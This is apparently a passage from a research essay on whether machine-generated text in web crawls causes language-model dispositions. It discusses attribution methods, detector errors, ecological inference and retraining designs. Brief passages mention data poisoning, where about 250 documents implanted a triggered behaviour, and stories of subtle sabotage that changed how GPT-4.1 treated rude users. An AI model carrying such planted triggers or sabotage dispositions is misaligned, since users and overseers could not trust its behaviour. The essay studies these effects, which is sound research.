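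A further test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same kind of information. Between different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one method compared words and the other compared meanings. The full rankings agreed even less, and rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on meaning. A researcher could therefore get very different lists of "responsible" documents by switching methods.

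Some disagreement is expected because shared wording and estimated influence are different things. But the comparison cannot show which list is right, and even methods that agree may share an error. The results also depend on which number is used to represent the behaviour. In one test reported in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), the same gradient method had an AUROC of 0.447, worse than guessing, when the researchers used the loss on the whole response, and 0.728 when they used the margin by which the model preferred its answer. A disposition such as deception has no obvious single number to represent it.

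*Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the usual loss with an internal representation of the trait. Ordinary influence functions gave high scores to examples with similar sentence structure, while this version favoured examples closer in meaning to the behaviour. The resulting list is easier to interpret, but that does not prove it is correct.

### How to judge an attribution

The standard test of attribution scores is to train models on many random subsets of the data and measure how well the scores predict each model's output. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs is called the linear datamodeling score. Random variation between training runs adds noise to the score, so researchers usually train several models per subset. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) estimates this variation and corrects for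 it, which cut the number of retrainings by a factor of two to five on three small models. But even a few complete retrainings of a large commercial model would be too expensive for most researchers.

According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), methods that use little compute have often given estimates that poorly match the results of retraining. A newer method, MAGIC, traces each document's effect back through the entire training process, so it needs a record of the training run as well as the final weights.

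Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that researchers should support each kind of claim with its own kind of evidence. An influence score can suggest which documents contributed. Showing why they contributed requires comparing competing explanations, and showing that a change to the data would help requires making the change. Even if the change helped, that would not prove the explanation right.

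An earlier attempt to make a small model less toxic illustrates this. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but damaged the model's general command of language. Attributing toxicity to whole documents was too coarse, because the document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Suppressing about 2% of tokens during training instead reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

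The same applies to the claim that machine-generated documents made the model flattering. Such documents differ from human ones in subject, tone, format and wording, any of which could be responsible. Reliable records of authorship would not show which one was. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models trained on synthetic tables with a complete record of how each table was made, and still concluded that "known provenance is not itself causal ground truth".

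### When attribution and detection are both uncertain

A researcher who attributes a disposition to machine-generated text has to show that certain documents influenced the model and that a language model wrote them. In a past crawl, both judgements are usually estimates. Suppose an attribution method retrieves 1,000 documents, of which 400 really influenced the disposition. A language model wrote 250 of the 1,000, and influence is unrelated to authorship. The researcher runs a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 4% false-positive rate.

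| Retrieved documents | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Influential and machine-generated | 100 | 80 |
| Influential and human-written | 300 | 12 |
| Not influential, machine-generated | 150 | 120 |
| Not influential, human-written | 450 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 230 |

The detector does well by the usual standard, since 200 of its 230 flags are right, a positive predictive value of 87%. But only 80 of the flagged documents (35%) are both machine-generated and influential. If the two kinds of error are independent, this share is the product of the two success rates:

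$$0.87\times0.40\approx0.35$$

Most of the retrieved documents had no influence, so a detector with no false positives would raise the share only to 40%, and better attribution would help much more.

The researcher can still estimate the machine-generated share of the 1,000 documents. The usual correction gives (23 − 4) / (80 − 4), or 25%, which is correct. But this estimate does not show how many of the influential documents are machine-generated. If influence and authorship were related, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 250, so machine text could make up anywhere from 0% to 62.5% of the influential documents.

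Visokay and colleagues estimate a machine-text share of 23.6% for August 2026, so a random sample of a recent crawl would contain about 25%. Finding that share among the retrieved documents therefore doesn't suggest that machine text caused the disposition. The researcher would need to compare the retrieved documents with others of similar length, date and subject that the method did not retrieve.

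The two kinds of error may also be related. If the disposition were a formal, deferential tone, the attribution method might favour human documents with that tone, and the detector might also be more likely to flag them. If the false-positive rate on the retrieved documents were 20% instead of 4%, the detector would flag 350 of the 1,000. A researcher who corrected using the usual 4% would estimate that 41% were machine-generated, although the true share is still 25%.

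Text matching can find copies of a phrase without showing who wrote it first. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes a prize-winning story that readers suspected was machine-written. Researchers searched for its wording with infini-gram and found that "sour tang of fermenting" echoed a line on a fan-fiction website. According to Ai2, a phrase's rarity can suggest what kind of source it came from but does not prove where it originated or who wrote it. A person may have invented the phrase, a model may have learned and repeated it, and someone may then have posted the model's version on a page that entered a later corpus. An archived copy from before 2022 would rule out ChatGPT as the phrase's origin, but a later model could still have picked it up from machine-written copies.

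The same difficulty would arise with Kimi K3. If Moonshot searched its training data and found a chatbot introducing itself as Claude, the sentence might come from a real answer by Claude, a user's joke or an article about K3's predecessors. To test whether those documents affected the model, Moonshot could retrain it once without them and once without an equal number of similar documents, then compare the two versions. To test whether machine authorship mattered, it would have to replace the machine-written text with human-written text that had the same content.

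## Inference about dispositions when only the overall share is known

Outsiders usually have neither a model's training corpus nor a list of the machine-generated documents in it. They may know only which crawls a developer used and roughly what share of those crawls was machine-generated. Statisticians use the term "ecological inference" for drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals like these. Political scientists rely on it because ballots are secret. They know how many votes each party won in a precinct and who lives there, but not who voted for whom.

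### Known totals and unknown cells

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) is the classic warning. It compares figures for people and for regions in the 1930 American census. Among people aged ten or over, 9.9% of the foreign-born and 3.1% of the native-born were illiterate. Yet regions with a larger share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy (correlation −0.619), probably because immigrants had settled mainly in regions where native-born people were more likely to be able to read.

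The same reversal could happen with crawls. Models trained on crawls with more machine text might flatter users more, even if machine-written pages were less flattering than human ones. That would happen if the human pages in those crawls had become more flattering for some other reason.

*A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) presents the problem as a table with known totals and unknown cells. Here is such a table for an invented corpus of 100,000 pages, of which 24% are machine-generated and 1% discuss AI assistants.

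| | About AI assistants | Other subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated | ? | ? | 24,000 |
| Human-written | ? | ? | 76,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The totals allow any number from 0 to 1,000 in the first cell, so the machine-generated share of the pages about AI assistants could be anything from 0% to 100%. Duncan and Davis published the general method for finding such limits in 1953. If π is the machine-generated share of the corpus and r is the share of documents that are of interest, then m, the machine-generated share of the documents of interest, must satisfy

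$$\max\left(0,\frac{\pi+r-1}{r}\right)\le m\le \min\left(1,\frac{\pi}{r}\right)$$

If the documents of interest made up half of this corpus, at most 48% of them could be machine-generated. If they made up 90% of it, between 16% and 27% of them would have to be. The overall share is therefore informative only when the documents of interest make up much of the corpus, and the documents behind a disposition may be a tiny part of it.

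### Narrower bounds from smaller groups

Totals for smaller groups can narrow the range. In one Pennsylvania precinct that King describes, 88% of adults were Hispanic and turnout was 19%, so turnout among Hispanic adults must have been between 7% and 21%. But turnout among everyone else could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

Types of website can play the role of precincts. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 5.8% of .gov pages contained machine-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. If the documents of interest make up half of all .gov pages, at most 11.6% of them contain such text, which would require that no other .gov pages do. If they make up only 5% of .gov pages, all of them could contain it.

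King shows that calculating the limits for each precinct and then combining them gives the narrowest limits for the whole district. Many scholars had used only the district's totals and concluded that the method was nearly useless. The next table applies King's procedure to an invented sample of 1,000 .com pages and 1,000 .gov pages, using the estimated shares for August 2026.

| Pages | Machine-generated or edited | Of interest | Most that can be both |
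|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 .com | 295 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 .gov | 58 | 500 | 58 |
| All 2,000, from the two rows above | 353 | 600 | 158 |
| All 2,000, from the totals alone | 353 | 600 | 353 |

The limit falls from 59% of the documents of interest to 26%. These limits are only as reliable as the estimated shares. If the true share on .gov were 8%, the limit in the earlier example would be 16% instead of 11.6%.

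Anyone who wants a single number has to add an assumption. The most common method, ecological regression, fits a straight line through the groups and assumes that people of one kind behave the same way wherever they live. King describes an expert witness who used it in a 1994 court case about Ohio's voting districts. The witness estimated that 109.63% of Black voters in one district had voted for the Democratic candidate, and 13 of the 23 estimates were above 100%.

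*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise that requires only the direction of certain differences. In an invented example, half the pages in a crawl are on one type of site, where 10% are machine-generated and 20% are flattering in tone. The other half are on a second type, where 40% are machine-generated and 29% are flattering. The aim is to estimate how much more often machine-generated pages are flattering than human ones.

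| Assumption | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −33 to +71 |
| Pages by the same kind of author are equally flattering on both types of site | +30 |
| Human and machine pages on the same type of site are equally flattering | +4 |
| Any differences between authors and between sites run in the same direction | +4 to +30 |

The last assumption is weaker than the two above it but is still enough to determine which kind of page is more often flattering. It might be reasonable here if the second type of site carried a lot of advertising, which would both attract machine text and make human authors more flattering.

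Elzayn and colleagues used this approach to compare Covid-19 vaccination rates among Republicans and Democrats from county totals. It narrowed the range for the difference by about 67% compared with using the totals alone. They supported the assumption with about one million individual health records. These records did not have to represent the whole population, because the researchers needed them only to show the direction of each difference. For a crawl, a modest sample of pages with documented authorship could serve the same purpose.

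*Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* uses 8,430 datasets with known individual answers to test improved bounds. Nobody has a comparable collection for web crawls. Even a completed table would show only who wrote the documents of interest, not whether those documents affected a model.

### Comparing models trained on different crawls

Researchers can look for an effect by training a model on each crawl and checking whether a disposition becomes stronger as machine text becomes more common. Hugging Face, which released FineWeb, did something similar with benchmark scores. For each of the 96 crawls, it trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on different random samples of 27 billion tokens, then averaged the scores of the last three saved versions of both models. The 192 models took more than 60,000 hours of computing on H100 processors.

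Models trained on some crawls were much worse than models trained on others. Hugging Face looked for an explanation in the most common web addresses and in leaked benchmark questions, but found nothing conclusive. Machine-generated text cannot be the general explanation, because most of the 96 crawls are older than ChatGPT.

Models trained on the last few crawls performed well, and the company wondered whether machine-generated text had helped. It knew of no foolproof detector, so it counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses: "delve", "intertwined", "certainly!", "dive into", "rich tapestry", "it's important to note" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until the spring 2023 crawl and then rose steeply.

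Hugging Face concluded only that machine text did not seem to drastically harm models of this size. That conclusion is fair, but it concerns ability rather than dispositions. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their FineWeb tests used academic benchmarks and models without any chatbot training. A model could score well on such benchmarks whether machine text had made it more flattering, less flattering or neither.

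A researcher could repeat the experiment with tests of dispositions, but the crawls would still differ in more than their share of machine text. Later crawls describe later events. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) infers the year a model treats as the present from the verb tenses it uses with different years, and finds that the dates in the model's pretraining text influence which year that is. People have also written far more about AI since ChatGPT's release, and Tice and colleagues found that removing most text about AI from a corpus made models choose misaligned actions less often. A model trained on a 2025 crawl might have a different attitude to AI because of what human journalists wrote.

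The mix of sites also changes, perhaps more slowly. Visokay and colleagues attribute only 1.4 points of the 21.7-point growth in machine text since 2021 to the rising share of pages on the least central sites. That figure does not rule out changes in what those sites publish.

Comparing finished models from different companies is even worse. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) studies how differently language models score the same earnings calls. It points out that each model has its own training cut-off date, so the date's effect is almost impossible to separate from the effects of everything else about the model.

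The control crawls from before 2022 offer a partial remedy, since any differences in disposition between models trained on them show how much ordinary changes in the web matter. A rise in the disposition after 2022 would be more convincing if it were larger than those differences, and more convincing still if it remained after the researcher matched pages by site, subject and length.

Detector errors can make the effect look too large in this design. Suppose a model flatters users 3 percentage points more often when its crawl is 30% machine-generated than when it contains no machine text. The true effect is 0.1 points for each percentage point of machine text. A detector with a false-positive rate of 4.5% and a sensitivity of 72.5% would flag 4.5% of the crawl with no machine text and 24.9% of the other. A researcher who treated these flagged shares as the true ones would divide 3 by 20.4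 and get 0.147 points, which is 47% too high. Correcting the shares for both error rates would remove this bias. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* describes the same bias in epidemiology, where random errors in recording who was exposed to a risk inflate the results of studies that compare groups but shrink the results of studies that compare individuals.

### Comparing flagged and unflagged text

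A researcher can train one model on pages that a detector flagged as machine-generated, and an otherwise identical model on the same amount of unflagged text. Taking both sets from one crawl removes differences in date. Detector errors make the measured effect too small, because the flagged set contains some human-written pages and the unflagged set contains some machine-generated ones.

Suppose that effects add up, so that a model trained on a share p of machine text shows the disposition at a level of a + bp. The full effect b is then the difference between training on machine text alone and training on human text alone. Among flagged pages, the machine-generated share is the positive predictive value (PPV). The negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that an unflagged page really is human-written, so the machine-generated share of the unflagged pages is 1 − NPV. The measured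 difference is

$$b\,\mathrm{PPV}-b\,(1-\mathrm{NPV})=b\,(\mathrm{PPV}+\mathrm{NPV}-1)$$

The table gives this factor for the error rates used earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.725 for both detectors.

| Prevalence | Open Pangram model, 4.5% false positives | Pangram 4, 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| 33% | 0.76 | 0.88 |

If machine text raised flattery by 10 points, a comparison based on the open model would show about 7.6 points at 33% prevalence and 1.4 at 1%. Dividing the measured difference by the factor recovers the full effect on average, but at 1% prevalence it also multiplies random variation between training runs by about seven. For Pangram 4, the factor falls as prevalence rises, because the unflagged pages then include more machine pages that it missed.

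Epidemiologists know this problem well. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* gives the example of a workplace hazard that affects 20% of workers and raises their risk of lung cancer by 50%. If a study's records identify exposed and unexposed workers correctly 80% of the time, the risk appears to rise by only about 20%.

Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that machine text had no effect. According to *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies*, random errors of this kind make real effects harder to find but should not create false ones in the simple case. They may create false effects if they are related to something else that influences the result.

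Detector errors are often related to the disposition being studied, since they depend on genre, layout and style. *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* calculates the bias that arises when records are more complete for some patients. If a risk factor doubles the risk of an illness, and the records capture 90% of drug use among patients with that factor but 50% among the rest, a harmless drug appears to raise the risk by 10%.

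A similar false effect could arise on the web. In the earlier example, human writers whose style resembled machine text wrote two-thirds of the flagged pages at 1% prevalence, but they would have written only 7% of the unflagged ones. Comparing flagged with unflagged pages would therefore pick up these writers' habits even if machine text had no effect. The dilution formula cannot correct this. The researcher would have to compare flagged pages with unflagged ones in a similar style, or use a detector that hardly ever flags human text.

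Any method of selecting text can change a model in ways that have nothing to do with authorship. In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small classifier to tell whether a text came from C4 or FineWeb, both filtered from Common Crawl. The classifier was right about 88% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. They also trained a classifier on three such corpora and applied it to text generated by three models, each trained on one of the corpora. It matched the text to the right corpus 89% of the time. A detector used to select pages is also a filter, so some differences between the two models may come from the format or subjects it happens to select.

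The assumption that effects add up can also fail. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to teach models of very different sizes a simple triggered behaviour. The unflagged text still contains many machine-written pages. If a few hundred of them could create a disposition, both models would acquire it and the comparison would show no difference.

A developer checking whether filtering is worthwhile would more likely compare the whole corpus with a version without the flagged pages. If 33% of the corpus is machine-generated, deleting the pages flagged by the open model would reduce that share to 12%. If effects add up, the comparison would show about 62% of the effect of removing all machine text.

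### Adding machine text in known amounts

Researchers can avoid detector errors by adding the machine text themselves. They could start with a crawl from before 2022 and replace none, 5%, 10% or 25% of its pages with machine-written pages on the same subjects. A disposition that grew steadily with the share of machine-written pages would be good evidence that this kind of machine text can produce it. Keeping the subjects the same separates the effect of machine authorship from the effect of more writing about AI.

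The result is hard to apply to a past model. If each percentage point of added text strengthened the disposition by 0.1 points, a simple calculation would attribute 2.4 points to a corpus that was 24% machine-generated. This calculation assumes that machine text on the web resembles the added text. Experimenters usually generate their text with one or two models and a few prompts and leave it unedited, whereas machine text on the web comes from many models and people have often edited it. The effect also depends on the text's content. In *Story Imprinting*, 100 stories about subtle sabotage changed how GPT-4.1 treated rude users, but nobody knows how many similar stories real crawls contain.

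Researchers could make the added text more realistic by using saved output from models of the right period or chatbot conversations that users have made public. They could also have people edit some of the pages before training. Even then, they would be testing a reconstruction of the machine text in the crawl.

### Clues in a finished model's output

All these comparisons work best on models that have had only pretraining, because chatbot training is another source of many dispositions. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts phrases that chatbots use about themselves. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a 383-billion-token corpus from before ChatGPT, and occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in the later Dolma 1.7. In two collections used for chatbot training, it occurs 2,664 and 4,907 times per billion tokens.

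A chatbot's way of talking about itself may therefore come mainly from this later training. Models often write the example conversations too, so someone could correctly trace a disposition to machine-generated text but wrongly attribute it to the crawls.

Mansour and Heckel prompted two pretrained models with a single random token and classified the output. The proportions of books, code, encyclopedia articles and general web text roughly matched the known training mixtures. Estimating the machine-generated share of a secret corpus this way would be harder, because everything a model writes is machine-generated and an ordinary detector might flag all of it. A classifier would have to distinguish the model's imitations of human pages from its imitations of machine pages, and nobody has shown that this works. The method also needs a model without chatbot training, because a chatbot responds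 to a random token by offering help.

Another of Mansour and Heckel's tests is more useful for the case of Kimi K3 and Claude. A small classifier could not tell answers by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 from answers by GPT-4o when the questions came from OpenHermes, a public training dataset, but it did much better with questions from two other datasets. They suggest that DeepSeek may have trained its model on GPT-4o's answers to the OpenHermes questions. They also showed that such training can make two models harder to tell apart. After they trained a Qwen model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers, a stronger classifier's accuracy in distinguishing the two fell from 97% to 80%.

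Researchers could compare K3 with Claude in the same way. If the two were unusually similar on one public set of questions but not on others, that would suggest K3's chatbot training included Claude's answers to those questions. Moderate similarity across all the sets would be consistent with both distillation and training on ordinary web crawls.

### Could have, probably contributed, caused

The claim that machine text could have produced a disposition requires evidence that such text can have this effect and that the training corpus may have contained it. The claim that it probably contributed also requires evidence from the text the model actually learned from, and evidence against the main rival explanations. The claim that it caused the disposition requires showing that the disposition would have been absent or weaker without that text. The table ranks the designs from weakest to strongest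 by the claims they support about a past model.

| Design | Strongest claim | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share alone | Machine text was probably in the corpus | Shares for each subject and type of site |
| Comparing models trained on different crawls | Could have | Matched pages, and the usual variation between crawls from before 2022 |
| Adding known machine text | Could have | Saved output from models of the period, including text that people edited |
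| Comparing flagged and unflagged text from the crawls used | Probably contributed | Error rates for each kind of page, and matching by style and subject |
| Retraining the same model without documents known to be machine-generated | Caused by those documents | Human-written replacements with the same content |

Adding known text ranks above comparing crawls because the experimenter controls what changes, although both support only the weaker claim. Comparing flagged and unflagged text gives less control but uses the real pages. A researcher could use the results of adding known text to predict how large a difference the comparison of flagged and unflagged text should find, after allowing for dilution. If the prediction held for several dispositions and crawls, "probably contributed" would be a reasonable conclusion.

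Even that claim would apply directly only to the small models in the experiment. To extend it to a commercial chatbot, the researcher would need to know that its developer used the same crawls and that the disposition persisted through the developer's filtering and chatbot training. Normally, only the developer can do the retraining in the last row. The retraining would need several runs with the documents and several without them, because even two runs on the same data can differ by chance.
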